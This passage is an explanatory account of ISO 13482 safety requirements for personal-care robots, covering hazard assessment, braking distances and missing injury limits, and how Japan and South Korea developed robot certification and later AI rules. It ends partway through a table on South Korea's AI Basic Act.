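ISO defines a robot as a powered mechanism that is programmable in at least two axes and has some ability to do its task without human intervention. ISO 13482 also covers simpler "robotic devices", which have fewer axes or less autonomy, when they do personal-care work. It does not cover the bed sensors that became common in Japanese nursing homes, because they have no powered mechanism.

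The three main types of personal-care robot have different purposes and somewhat different hazards.

| Type | Purpose | Example | A hazard to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile servant robot | Travels to do serving tasks with people, such as handling objects or exchanging information | A robot that fetches a drink | The object is not what the robot expected |
| Physical assistant robot | Helps users do a task by adding to their own abilities | A powered suit or walking aid | The robot does not fit the user's body |
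| Person carrier robot | Takes people to a destination | A powered seat or standing platform | The robot slips or rolls over on a bad surface |

Some physical assistants, such as powered suits, fasten to the body, while others, such as powered walking aids, do not. In an emergency, a user can let go of a walking aid but has to move with a suit.

The standard does not apply to toys, flying or water-borne robots, industrial robots, medical devices, robots for military or public-force use, or anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. It also excludes robots made before its publication, such as the four URC models and the machines at the Aichi exposition. ISO notes that the standard's safety principles may still be useful for the excluded types.

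The boundary with toys is awkward for care robots, since a robot dog such as Genibo could be either a toy or a companion.

ISO 13482 mainly protects people, but it also covers pets and property where appropriate. It applies to correct use and to other conditions that a designer can reasonably foresee, so a manufacturer has to consider that a child might climb on the robot even if the manual forbids it.

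### Listing hazards and estimating risk

The designer of a machine like the 150-kilogram fetching robot in ISO's 2019 guide would start with the list of typical hazards in an annex to the standard. The main text sorts hazards into 15 groups, including battery charging, the robot's shape, its motion, wear, wrong decisions by the robot, navigation errors, and people failing to notice the robot.

The annex is only a starting point, because ISO requires a separate search for hazards for every design. The designer has to consider that users differ widely in knowledge and physical condition, and that people and animals may move suddenly, such as a cat jumping in front of the robot from the side or from above.

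ISO distinguishes unintended movement from movement that is normal but unexpected. For example, a robot that turns around to recharge may be working correctly and still knock over someone standing behind it.

Next, the designer estimates the risk from each hazard by combining how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. ISO prescribes no formula, but it asks designers to choose a suitable method case by case and to pay particular attention to situations in which the robot may touch someone. A designer who uses a number, such as a maximum contact force, must show that the measurement is valid and, if the number comes from another source, that it suits this robot.

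The manufacturer also makes the most important judgment, which is how much risk is acceptable. ISO sets no general threshold because the answer depends on what the robot is for. That is sensible up to a point, since someone who cannot stand up without a robot may reasonably accept more risk from it than someone who wants a drink from the kitchen. But the manufacturer also wants to sell the robot, which is a good reason to have someone outside the company check its decision.

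### Design first, warnings last

ISO requires designers to deal with each hazard in a set order. Its rules on battery charging are a simple example:

1. Change the design so that the hazard disappears or shrinks. The designer shapes the plugs and contacts so that nobody can touch a live part by accident, and keeps the charging current as low as is reasonably practicable.
2. Add protective measures against the danger that remains. The contacts become live only when the robot connects to them, and the charger automatically supervises the process to prevent overloading.
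3. Tell users about any risk that is still left, in the manual and in markings on the robot.

ISO puts design ahead of safeguards and instructions because a safe shape or a weak motor is likely to stay safe. Even good safeguards can fail, people sometimes bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. The order also stops a company from printing a warning just because it is cheaper than fixing the problem.

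Designers may use measures that the standard does not describe if those measures reduce the risk at least as much. This matters for a new kind of product because the drafters could not have thought of every solution in 2014.

Finally, someone has to check the result. ISO 13482 lists eight methods for this: inspecting the robot, testing it in practice, taking measurements, watching it operate, and examining its circuit diagrams, software, risk assessment, or drawings and other documents. It recommends suitable methods for each significant hazard.

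Four of the eight methods involve reading documents or code. Reading can reveal faults that would take years to show up in a test, such as a wiring error that matters only when a second part fails. But it can't show how a confused resident will react when the robot approaches the bed.

ISO separates verification, which shows that a robot meets its specified requirements, from validation, which shows that it meets the requirements of its intended use. Staff at the Sakura care home found the lifting robot Hug too big for some rooms. A robot like Hug could meet every specification for its motors and still be a poor choice for a narrow bedroom.

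### How reliable a safety function has to be

Many protective measures depend on electronics. For a robot to stop when a person comes close, a sensor, a computer and a brake all have to work at that moment. ISO calls such a stop a safety-related control function, and the designer has to decide how reliable to make it.

ISO 13482 takes its approach to this from two general standards for machines, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. ISO 13849 has five "performance levels", a to e, each of which limits how often a function may fail in a way that leaves people unprotected. The last column of the table applies those limits to 1,000 robots that each run 2,000 hours a year.

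| Performance level | Less than one dangerous failure in | Most failures a year among 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 hours | 200 |
| b | 100,000 hours | 20 |
| c | About 333,000 hours | 6 |
| d | 1 million hours | 2 |
| e | 10 million hours | 0.2 |

A dangerous failure in this sense does not always injure anyone. If a fetching robot's stopping function fails in an empty corridor, no one is hurt, but someone could be if they step in front of the robot before anybody notices the fault.

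To choose a level under ISO 13849, the designer asks how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. A heavy robot that works all day among frail people scores badly on all three and needs level e. If the robot is so light and soft that it could cause only a minor injury, the required level falls to c, even if people are often nearby and can't avoid it. A safer body therefore allows simpler and cheaper electronics, which is another reason to begin with the design.

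These failure rates mainly describe parts that break. A camera can work perfectly while the software mistakes a person lying on the floor for a rug, and the camera's failure rate doesn't include that mistake. ISO 13482 covers such errors separately, as hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions.

### Stopping for a person

ISO 13482 divides the area around a robot into zones. In the monitored space, the robot's sensors can detect a person. When someone enters the safeguarded space, the robot reacts, perhaps by slowing down, changing course or limiting its force. When someone enters the protective stop space, it stops. The zones can grow or shrink as the robot moves.

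The designer has to work out how large the protective stop space should be. A robot first travels some distance while its sensors and computer react, and then some more while it brakes. If it moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and slows at a constant rate *a*, the total distance is

*d = vt + v² / 2a*

Suppose the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² (illustrative values, not taken from the standard). The last column shows the gap it needs if a person keeps walking toward it at 1 m/s until it stops.

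| Robot's speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total | Gap needed with a person approaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.13 m | 0.23 m | 0.93 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 0.70 m | 1.90 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.40 m | 2.00 m | 2.40 m | 4.60 m |

Doubling the speed from 1 to 2 m/s more than triples the stopping distance, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 2 m/s, a robot would need a clear view of almost five meters to stop for an approaching person, which is more than many living rooms offer. At 20 km/h, the fastest speed the standard covers, it would travel about 16.5 meters before stopping, so a speed within the standard's scope can still be unsafe in a home.

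If someone steps out of a doorway half a meter in front of the robot while it is moving at 1 m/s, the robot covers 0.2 meters before it starts to brake. It has only 0.3 meters left, so it hits the person at about 0.63 m/s.

The designer could fit stronger brakes. At 2 m/s² the robot would stop in 0.45 meters, just in time. But a tall robot that brakes hard may tip over or drop what it is carrying, and the standard treats instability as a hazard too. The designer could instead choose a motor that can't drive the robot faster than 0.8 m/s. The robot would then stop in 0.48 meters with the original brakes. It would take longer to bring the drink, but few users would mind.

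Neither solution covers every case, because someone may step out 30 centimeters from the robot. The designer has to accept that the robot will occasionally touch someone, and work out how hard a touch is safe.

### The missing injury limits

In the opening pages of ISO 13482, published in 2014, ISO warned that "no exhaustive and internationally recognized data", such as limits for pain or injury, existed for collisions between robots and people. Researchers had studied how much pressure adults can tolerate and how robots injure different parts of the body, but there was no complete set of figures for children, older people or pregnant women. ISO expected to include such figures in a future edition.

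ISO 13482 requires the designer to show that the risk is acceptable but doesn't give the number needed to decide whether it is. This was a serious gap in a standard for care robots. When the 150-kilogram fetching robot hits someone at 0.63 m/s, it carries about 30 joules of energy. A healthy adult might only be bruised, but an 89-year-old could fall and break a hip.

In 2016 ISO published better data for factories in ISO/TS 15066, which gives limits for contact between industrial robots and workers. Its pain limits come from tests on healthy adults, so a designer of care robots can't simply copy them. ISO had already recognized this problem with another standard's figures for how fast people approach machines. In a footnote to ISO 13482, it told designers to consider whether those figures were relevant to older people and children.

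Panasonic ran into this lack of numbers when it developed Resyone, an electric care bed. Half of the bed detaches to become a reclining wheelchair with the person still on it, so care staff do not have to lift anyone between the two. Resyone's makers, in a published account of their work with ISO 13482, described the standard as conceptual, with few numerical limits.

Existing standards supply some of the limits needed to design such a bed. A finger could get caught as the two halves join, and ISO 13854, one of the 31 supporting standards, gives 25 millimeters as the smallest gap that will not crush a finger. The designer also needs to know how hard a moving backrest may press on someone with fragile bones who can't call for help. No general machine standard is likely to give that limit, so the company has to determine its own and justify it.

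There are good reasons to keep a standard conceptual. Personal-care robots include suits, carts and beds, and a speed limit that works for one would be pointless for another. Companies had also sold very few of these robots by 2014, so the drafters had little experience for setting numerical limits, and fixed ones might have ruled out good designs or allowed bad ones.

That argument works much better for robot designs than for the human body. Designs differ, but the force that breaks an older person's wrist does not depend on which company made the robot. If somebody had paid for the research, ISO could have set limits based on what the body can withstand, without waiting for the market to settle on a design. Small companies would have gained the most, since they can least afford their own injury studies. Buyers could also have compared robots that met the standard more easily.

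### Two technical reports

ISO later added two technical reports, which give advice but add no requirements. ISO/TR 23482-2, the 2019 guide with the fetching robot, helps designers apply the standard. It includes extra guidance for people with little experience of risk assessment, which suggests that some users had found the standard hard to follow. It also discusses how to apply the standard to service robots outside personal care.

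ISO/TR 23482-1, published in 2020, describes test methods for personal-care robots. Some apply to all of these robots, others only to mobile ones or only to wearable ones. The report filled part of the gap, because laboratories can compare results only if they test in the same way.

The manufacturer still uses its own risk assessment to choose which tests to run and with what values. It may also decide that other tests are acceptable. A shared method for measuring collision force is useful, but it does not set a safe limit for that force.

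### The second edition

ISO reviewed the 2014 edition in 2020 and confirmed it without changes. It marked the standard for revision in July 2021, and the ISO working group on service-robot safety began the project that November. National standards bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft on July 24, 2025.

The project then seems to have stalled. In June 2026 the ISO catalogue still listed the 2014 edition as current and the new edition as under development, waiting for formal approval. The August bulletin from ISO (2026) does not include ISO 13482 among the final drafts that went out for a vote in July. The second edition was therefore still unpublished at the start of August 2026, almost five years after work on it began.

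Some companies write as if the updated standard were already available. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a testing company's webinar advertisement, refers to "the updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard". Intertek was probably anticipating the publication date, and ISO's records are better evidence of whether the standard has been published. A manufacturer should check ISO's catalogue before designing to either edition.

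ISO's 2024 draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is much broader than the first edition in some respects and narrower in others.

| | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in the title | Personal care robots | Service robots |
| Use | Personal care | Personal and professional services |
| Main types | Mobile servant, physical assistant, person carrier | Stationary, mobile, wearable |
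| Carrying people | Covered | No requirements |
| Pets and property | Covered where appropriate | Scope limited mainly to human safety |
| Data privacy and cybersecurity | No separate clause | New clause |
| Riding in elevators | No separate clause | New clause |
| Length in English | 79 pages | 124 pages |

The new title reflects the market, where professional robots have sold far better than home-care robots. ISO's draft excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that already have standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission, although these are the best-selling home robots.

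Removing person carriers makes the standard less useful for care. A company developing another bed like Resyone would find no requirements for moving a person across a room. The draft might still apply to the bed's other functions, because ISO includes robots with several uses if one of them is within the scope.

The elevator clause covers only the technical side of the problem Kim Jun raised. ISO adds an example of how to evaluate the safety of a robot boarding an elevator.

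The draft gives much more space to the reliability of safety functions than the 2014 edition, whose subclause on required safety performance took up about two pages. The draft has separate subclauses on the severity of harm, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it, and a binding 17-page annex on the performance that safety functions need. Another annex gives an example of how to evaluate braking distance. Designers would have to work out less for themselves than under the 2014 edition.

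The draft has no comparable treatment of robots that learn from data, and none of its clause titles mention AI or machine learning. The closest clause, on autonomous decisions and actions, is about a page long, roughly the same as the matching clause in the 2014 edition. A vision system trained on millions of images would fall under this clause and the one on sensing the environment, as would much simpler software.

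This is a weakness, because learned software makes two steps of the procedure harder. Nobody wrote the software's rules by hand, so designers can't easily list the ways it might go wrong. They also learn less from examining it and have to rely more on practical tests. If the manufacturer retrains the system after the sale, earlier test results may no longer apply. General rules on wrong decisions still cover such a robot, but they give its designer little specific help.

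The omission may cause difficulties in Europe. ISO prepared the draft with the European standards body, CEN, and its annexes connect it to the European Union's machinery laws. If the EU cites the standard in its *Official Journal*, authorities will presume that a robot built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Unlike the draft's clause titles, the EU's 2023 machinery regulation explicitly mentions machine learning, and it requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behavior evolves through learning.

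Critics want more from the revision than a clause on AI. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the update has no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for the complexities of people and robots working together. In the article, Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at ETRI, the laboratory that wrote the main server software for URC, argues that this is a problem.

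Lee's criticism is strongest on limits. The scope of the 2024 draft no longer includes the warning about missing collision data, but designers are still asked, in a footnote, to consider whether approach-speed figures suit older people and children. This suggests the figures ISO promised in 2014 are still incomplete. The criticism is weaker on test methods, given the new annexes and the 2020 technical report, though braking distance is much easier to test than how a person with dementia will behave around a robot. ISO cannot provide enforcement, since its standards are voluntary.

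Research on newer robots is also uneven. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that key safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or social questions. A committee writing rules on how people come to trust or misjudge a robot would have less evidence than one writing rules on collisions.

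ISO has begun a standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, for the requirements that service and industrial robots share. It was still a working draft in April 2026. The draft defines an industrial environment as a workplace that bars or restricts public access, while service robots may work anywhere and with people of any age or ability.

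## Who wrote the safety rules, and whether they kept pace

Manufacturers helped write ISO 13482, which lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. In Japan, a public agency paid robot makers, laboratories and a certification body to develop safety tests together, and this group then submitted a draft of the standard to ISO. In South Korea, ministries and industry bodies produced a series of mostly voluntary schemes. Both governments promoted service robots for years before they had proper rules for them, but the rules were in place before many people owned the kind of robot ISO 13482 covers.

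### METI's safety principle

The Robot Policy Committee set out METI's approach in May 2006, starting from the idea that a robot has to be useful. A few months later, Takahashi called it "nonsense" to discuss the safety of robots that nobody uses. Users would accept some risk in return for a benefit, once the manufacturer had done what it could to reduce the danger. The committee also wanted more study of who would be liable if a robot hurt someone anyway.

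This bargain is reasonable when the same person gets the benefit and takes the risk. Someone who cannot walk may sensibly accept a small chance of a fall in exchange for getting around the house. It is harder to defend when the benefit and the risk go to different people. A lifting robot protects the care worker's back, but the resident bears the risk of a fall. Takahashi's account covers makers and users but not bystanders, such as a visitor whom a delivery robot hits in a corridor. That visitor has gained nothing from the robot and never agreed to the risk.

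The committee asked METI for a safety guideline and for a center to collect accident reports and examples of good practice. METI issued the guideline in 2007. According to *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots*, the April draft called for every advanced robot to log the injuries it caused. This was a good idea, since hardly anyone had data on such injuries. Manufacturers had reason to dislike it, because an injured person's lawyer could ask for the log.

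The guideline was voluntary but had some influence. When NEDO began its safety project in 2009, it told participants to follow the guideline when assessing their robots' risks.

### NEDO's project and the Tsukuba test center

METI set up a new robot policy group in September 2008. Slides published by Japan's Cabinet Office show that the group included robot makers, service providers, users and researchers, and that safety rules were on the agenda for all of them. In March 2009 a METI panel recommended that Japan's planned domestic standards eventually become the international ones. Officials told The Japan Times that a neutral third party had to establish the standards.

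NEDO's project began a few months later and cost ¥7.4 billion over five years, slightly more than a year's sales of all non-industrial robots in Japan when the Robot Policy Committee reported. NEDO's own record of the project, *事業原簿* (2014), reports that in 2009 Japan had a national standard for electric wheelchairs but none for other robots that carry people or move among them. It also had no agreed way of testing such robots and no certification scheme for them.

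Eight organizations developed the tests:

- the Japan Automobile Research Institute, which ran the test center
- AIST, whose robotics head, Hirohisa Hirukawa, led the project
- the national institute for occupational safety and health
- Nagoya University
- the Japan Quality Assurance Organization (JQA), a certification body
- a second, smaller certification company
- the Japan Robot Association
- a foundation for manufacturing technology

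Robot makers, including Panasonic, Toyota, Honda and Cyberdyne, made up the other half of the project. They built robots with new safety features and lent them for testing. The results helped the test developers improve their methods and the makers improve their robots.

An automobile institute was a sensible choice because it already had experience with crash-test dummies. The researchers used data from car accidents and crash tests to estimate how badly a robot collision would hurt someone. For a robot arm that traps part of the body, they compared the pressure with published figures on pain. They also developed tests for tipping over, wear, skin injuries from wearable robots, and whether sensors detect obstacles in time.

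Most of this equipment went into a new center in Tsukuba, northeast of Tokyo. In its 2010 slides, METI expected the center to be ready around November of that year and called it the only one of its kind in the world. NEDO's outside reviewers visited it in September 2014 for their final evaluation, *「生活支援ロボット実用化プロジェクト」事後評価報告書* (2014). One of them thought Japan should have built it much earlier and suspected that companies had been losing business in the meantime because of safety worries.

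The government did supervise the spending. At a public spending review in 2012, officials told NEDO to concentrate on the test methods, which would help every manufacturer, and to leave companies to pay for problems specific to their own products. Fuji Heavy Industries, whose cleaning robot had left the project that March, turned out to have misused public funds, and NEDO recovered them by January 2013.

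Certificates followed quickly. JQA's scheme has two phases. JQA first examines the company's design process and risk assessment, then checks the factory's quality control and the results of tests on the finished product. It continues checking after it issues the certificate.

Another set of Cabinet Office slides gives the dates. Cyberdyne's powered suit HAL received the first certificate on February 27, 2013, against the draft standard. ISO published the final version at the beginning of February 2014, and two more products, Panasonic's bed and wheelchair Resyone and a safety system from Daifuku, had certificates by February 17. JQA could certify them within about two weeks because it had spent several years practicing on the project's robots.

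### Who drafted ISO 13482

AIST slides from 2020, also published by the Cabinet Office, state that the NEDO consortium submitted the draft of ISO 13482 and led the discussion until ISO published it. NEDO's project record says only that the project "contributed" to the standard.

Japan was probably one of several countries that shaped ISO's safety standard for personal-care robots, though it may well have supplied more of the material than any other. *ISO TC184/SC2（로봇 및 로봇장치）총회* (Park 박, 2007), a Korean standards official's report on a meeting in Washington, shows that ISO's team on these robots was already at work in June 2007, two years before NEDO's project started. The team, led by Gurvinder Virk, had nine members from eight countries. Japanese, French and Korean members reported on robots in their countries, and a Korean professor presented work on safety tests. Japan could not have passed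 the standard alone, because other countries' standards bodies also had to approve the final text.

There were good reasons to involve manufacturers. In 2009 they had nearly all the robots and most of the knowledge of how the robots failed. An outside committee could not have developed a collision test without robots to try it on. Companies also had a selfish reason to want decent rules, since one bad accident with a competitor's robot could frighten customers away from every company's robots.

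But NEDO's record openly states other motives. It says European certifiers work with manufacturers from the start when drafting a standard, which gives European industry a market advantage. It also raises concerns that Japanese companies would have to give design secrets to foreign certifiers, and that excessive safety rules could make robots much less useful or much more expensive. These are fair concerns for an industry ministry, but they differ from those of the people a robot might injure.

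Potential users had little representation in the project. It included two public institutes that knew them well, one for rehabilitation and one for geriatrics, but its membership list has no organization of care workers, consumers or older people. Participants also signed secrecy pledges before the project's general meetings. Companies would have been unlikely to share their designs with rivals without these pledges, but the secrecy made it difficult for outsiders to follow the debate.

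In 2011 reviewers found the choice of safety criteria somewhat self-centered and asked for criteria that would reassure ordinary people as well as researchers. At the public review in 2013, reviewers told the government to debate safety standards openly and draw on a wider range of knowledge. NEDO responded with lectures, seminars and conference papers, which would have informed people about the standard without giving them much chance to change it. By then ISO was close to finishing the standard.

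One of the final reviewers said that for robots that people ride, the project had protected the rider well but seemed to have treated collisions with other people as unavoidable and asked only how much injury was tolerable. METI's 2006 principle has the same weakness, since the person in the robot's way gets none of the benefit. Another reviewer defended the general idea, arguing that no machine is perfectly safe and that certification lets users accept the remaining danger in advance. A passerby can't accept it in advance, though a buyer who reads the manual may.

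The test laboratory, the certifier (JQA) and the association that proposed standards to ISO all belonged to the project, and the first three certificates all went to project members. There is no evidence that JQA was lenient, but it had spent five years developing the products' safety cases with their makers, which makes its certificates less credible than those of an independent certifier. One reviewer suggested letting foreign certifiers such as UL and TÜV take part. This would have helped, although certifiers that compete for customers also have an incentive not to be too strict.

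Manufacturers were the right people to help design the tests, because measuring how hard a robot hits a dummy takes engineering skill. They had a much weaker claim to decide what counts as a pass. Nursing-home residents and their families should have had a say in how hard a robot may hit a resident.

### Certificates and the robots people bought

Japan had issued three certificates by February 2014. AIST counted seven certified robots in 2015, when four companies had begun selling theirs, and the 2020 slides list 17 types of certified device as of September 2020. On average, between two and three new types were certified each year after ISO published the standard. The certified devices include Honda's walking aid, a motorized walker from RT Works and SASUKE, a machine for lifting people out of bed.

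One of the first two products certified to the final standard for personal-care robots had little to do with care. It was a system Daifuku developed for fast-moving vehicles in distribution centers. Much of the later demand for service robots also came from warehouses.

Several of NEDO's reviewers doubted that many companies would seek certification. Companies did not have to get certified or use the test center, and nobody knew whether customers would pay more for a certified robot. Most of the project's members were large companies. Smaller companies would need money and specialist staff to use its results, and a serious accident could put them out of business.

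Most of the robots that people bought came under older rules or none specific to robots. About 1,700 Paro seals had been sold at ¥350,000 each by September 2010, more than three years before the standard. METI considered robots like Paro less of a problem because they had little forceful contact with people. Robot vacuums fell under the ordinary rules for household appliances. Japanese product liability law covered all of these machines.

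Japanese traffic law had no category for robots that people ride, so nobody could use them on public roads, even if JQA had certified them as safe. The government allowed trials in a special zone in Tsukuba from June 2011 and extended the arrangement nationwide in July 2015. The 2020 slides still reported no progress on relaxing the rules for ordinary use.

Another gap was in how organizations use robots. A well-designed lifting robot can still drop someone if the nursing home doesn't train its staff. Manufacturers had ISO 13482, which covers design, for five years before companies that provide services with robots got a standard of their own. Japan published that standard, JIS Y 1001, in 2019, and it covers how providers manage safety. ISO members began discussing an international version in September 2020.

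The published record doesn't show whether certified robots hurt fewer people than uncertified ones. The clearest figure is still from the 2005 exposition in Aichi, where the robots caused no accidents in six months. METI's draft guideline had called for injury logs. The Robot Policy Committee had wanted a center to collect accident reports, and NEDO's plan suggested getting insurers to supply them. The project built a website for safety information, but NEDO's summary of the results lists 141 peer-reviewed papers, 40 patent applications and three certificates, with no figure for injuries or recalls.

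An absence of reported injuries would not prove much. With so few robots in use, even a fairly dangerous design might not have hurt anyone yet. Honda's paid trial of its walking aid in 2014, for example, involved only 100 devices. Such small numbers become informative only when combined across companies and years, which is a good reason to collect accident reports from the start.

### South Korea's certificates

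South Korean officials recognized early that home robots needed rules. In about 2004, Lee and Park found that the country had no laws or institutions for these robots, and described the industry ministry's plan to fill the gap. The ministry would set safety standards for each level of robot intelligence, write rules on compensation, and certify each type of robot. In the same passage, Lee and Park wrote that any laws holding back robot development would be revised.

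Robot companies wanted much the same combination. Their association commissioned a legal study from a lawyer, Lee (이철), who published a summary as *지능형 서비스 로봇 법·제도개선방안연구*. Lee asked the government to pass a special law promoting service robots and to remove or relax rules that hindered them. Lee also wanted a safety regime, because these robots move around by themselves and handle personal information. The National Assembly passed the special law, the Intelligent Robots Act, in 2008, but did much less about safety.

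The information ministry's URC project had its own certificate by then. *URC 로봇 인증제도 개발*, by Jeong and Park (정 and 박), describes how the Telecommunications Technology Association, which writes Korean communications standards, began developing it in January 2006. The association planned to start certifying in August, two months before the finished robots came out. A committee of academics and company representatives set the criteria. Manufacturers applied to the association, which either ran the tests itself or had specialist laboratories run them.

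| Group of criteria | What the tests covered | Already compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Radio and electrical | Interference with other devices, safety of the charger's power supply | Radio approval, power supply |
| Communications | Whether the robot could exchange data with the server and with other wireless equipment | No |
| Services | Basic functions such as housework, information, security and lessons | No |
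| Safety and reliability | Electric shock, fire, injury in a collision, operation in heat and cold | No |

The compulsory items show that home robots were partly regulated. General law on electrical goods already covered faulty chargers, which can burn a house down. The main addition for safety was the collision test, which estimated how badly the robot would hurt someone it ran into. Families in the pilot could have benefited from this test more than seven years before ISO 13482.

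Much of the rest was about making the network work, and a robot that fails to connect to its server is a nuisance but rarely a danger. Jeong and Park acknowledged another aim, which was to give South Korea a decisive international lead by setting the world's first standards for intelligent robots. When the government abolished the information ministry in 2008, the certificate presumably lost most of its purpose along with the rest of URC.

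The Intelligent Robots Act introduced a different certificate that year, a voluntary quality mark, which also did not last. In January 2016 the National Assembly deleted Articles 10 to 16 of the Act and rewrote Article 9, which now provides only that the minister "may establish policies" to secure the quality of robots and encourage their use. The deleted articles most likely contained the detailed rules for the quality mark, since they came directly after Article 9 and no such mark appears in the current Act's headings.

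The amended Act gives no reason for the change. One plausible reason is that South Korea had too many certification schemes. Choi (최환용, 2010) complained in *기준인증제도 선진화를 위한 법제정비방안 연구* that ministries had created overlapping schemes that confused consumers and often failed to match international standards. Choi was writing about certification in general, but a voluntary Korean mark for robots would have looked especially redundant once ISO 13482 existed.

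Binding rules came only when robots were about to go outdoors. Members of the National Assembly introduced a bill on August 19, 2022, and it took effect on November 17, 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. It set conditions for operating delivery and security robots in public. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources lists provisions on safety certification, compulsory insurance and revoking a certificate.

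Legislators needed only 15 months for this, so the earlier delay was not due to any great difficulty in passing robot laws. They probably acted because the robots now affected pedestrians, who have no say in what shares the sidewalk with them, whereas a family can return a home robot it dislikes. Compulsory insurance is particularly useful here because someone knocked over by a delivery robot can be paid even if its owner has no money. Companies also benefited because the law specified what they had to do to operate outdoors.

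### Two ways to measure the delay

The main intervals look like this, with Japan's factory robots for comparison.

| Starting point | Rule | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's factory robots become widespread, 1980 | Workplace rules for robots, 1983 | About 3 years |
| Japan Robot Association's forecast, May 2001 | ISO 13482, February 2014 | 12 years 9 months |
| METI's safety principle, May 2006 | ISO 13482, February 2014 | 7 years 9 months |
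| South Korea names robots a growth engine, 2003 | URC certificate, planned for August 2006 | About 3 years |
| Intelligent Robots Act, March 2008 | Certificates and insurance for outdoor robots, November 2023 | 15 years 8 months |

Safety rules clearly came later than promotion. Japan had a market forecast nearly 13 years before it had an international standard, and South Korea had a law on robot theme parks more than 15 years before it required insurance for any robot. The URC certificate is the exception, but it belonged to a single program and was voluntary except for the radio and electrical items.

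ISO 13482 looks early compared with the rules for factory robots. The labor ministry added robot rules to its workplace safety ordinance only in 1983, according to Fujimori (藤森) in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*. Robot production had already reached ¥78 billion a year by 1980, so the ministry was regulating a large and fast-growing industry. When ISO 13482 appeared, hardly any household had a care robot.

In Japan this order was partly deliberate. Under METI's 2010 timetable, safety standards and certification were to be in place by the end of fiscal 2013 (March 2014), followed by large-scale use in hospitals and nursing homes from fiscal 2014 and in private homes by about 2020. The standard was on time, but private homes still had very few care robots well after 2020.

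Rivalry also helped. NEDO's record mentions South Korea's robot quality body as a reason for Japan to hurry, and Jeong and Park mention how much money Japan was putting into robot standards. Each government hoped that writing the first rules would help its companies sell robots abroad. That gave both governments a reason to act before there was much of a market or any serious accident, but less reason to make the rules strict.

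Luck also had a lot to do with the timing. If the 2001 forecast had been right, Japanese households would have been spending ¥1.5 trillion a year on robots by 2010. With the growth the Japan Robot Association expected after that, they would have spent about ¥6.7 trillion by the end of 2013. At ¥200,000 each, that would have put about 33 million robots in Japanese homes before the first edition of ISO 13482 was published.

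Officials would probably have moved faster in that case. They would have had accidents to investigate, more robots to test and worried voters to answer. The labor ministry's record with factory robots suggests a ministry can act within a few years when it has to. METI could also have made its 2007 guideline binding while it waited for ISO.

But the work could have gone only so much faster. NEDO's project took five years, even with generous funding and the cooperation of most of the important companies. At the growth rate the association's forecast required, home-robot sales would have increased about 60-fold in that time. Rules can be ready for a market if work on them starts five years before it takes off, but most of the growth will happen without them if work starts when sales are already doubling every ten months.

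Revising a standard is also slow, as the long wait for the second edition of ISO 13482 shows. For robots that run on AI, Japan has again started with a voluntary guide, as METI did in 2007. A robotics subgroup at the AI Safety Institute completed the new guide in July 2026.

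## How current AI strategies combine promotion and safety

Lawmakers usually respond to a new technology after it has caused harm. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on South Korea's AI law, Yang (양승엽, 2025) thinks AI is different. Governments want to promote it early to help the economy, while the public wants protection from harms that nobody has experienced yet. Because these demands come at the same time, the same law or ministry often has to meet both.

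### South Korea's ethics principles

South Korea began governing AI by issuing ethics guidance, as it had with robots. A government agency issued AI ethics guidelines in 2018, and in December 2020 the science ministry published national standards with three principles and ten requirements. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring either document.

In the same week, a government roadmap for AI legislation set out 30 legal reforms. Its summary opens with the economic case, citing forecasts by the consulting firms McKinsey and PwC that AI would add $13 trillion to $15.7 trillion in value by 2030. It then covers biased hiring software and changes in employment. Japanese officials had similarly used the 2001 robot forecast to argue for government action.

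South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, after a committee merged about 20 competing bills, and the Act took effect on January 22, 2026. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, says in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy—and One Weak Link Could Break It* (2025) that South Korea was the first country to combine a national AI strategy, an industrial policy and regulations in one statute.

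The Act has a broader purpose than the Intelligent Robots Act. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, Article 1 lists human rights and dignity as well as quality of life and national competitiveness. The chapter on developing the industry has 17 articles and the chapter on ethics and trust has 10, according to the list of article headings from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). Judging by the numbering, legislators have inserted three articles since the Act passed, all in the industry chapter. The split is still much more even than in the Intelligent Robots Act, which had one article on ethics and 11 on theme parks.

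According to the law firm Shin & Kim, Article 27 empowers the government to establish ethics principles. As under Article 18 of the robot law, the government may therefore act but does not have to. This time it acted within eight months. The government's text, dated August 21, 2026, presents the principles as common values for everyone who develops or uses AI.

The word "may" therefore can't explain why the robot charter never appeared. The science ministry had a published set of standards from 2020 to build on, while the industry ministry had a disputed draft and a workshop whose participants could not agree on what a robot was. The AI principles also avoid such questions, which probably helped.

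South Korea's AI ethics principles are no stricter than the charter would have been. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) lists three values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles, such as privacy and accountability. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy center at Gachon University, told the newspaper that there is no penalty for ignoring them. An industry official said that companies already had to do most of these things and expected little practical effect. The government plans to add example cases and checklists for each sector, and companies would fill in the checklists themselves.

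### The duties that bind in South Korea

The AI Basic Act's main requirements are in the articles after the ethics principles. The table follows the analysis in the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

| Duty | Who has it | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
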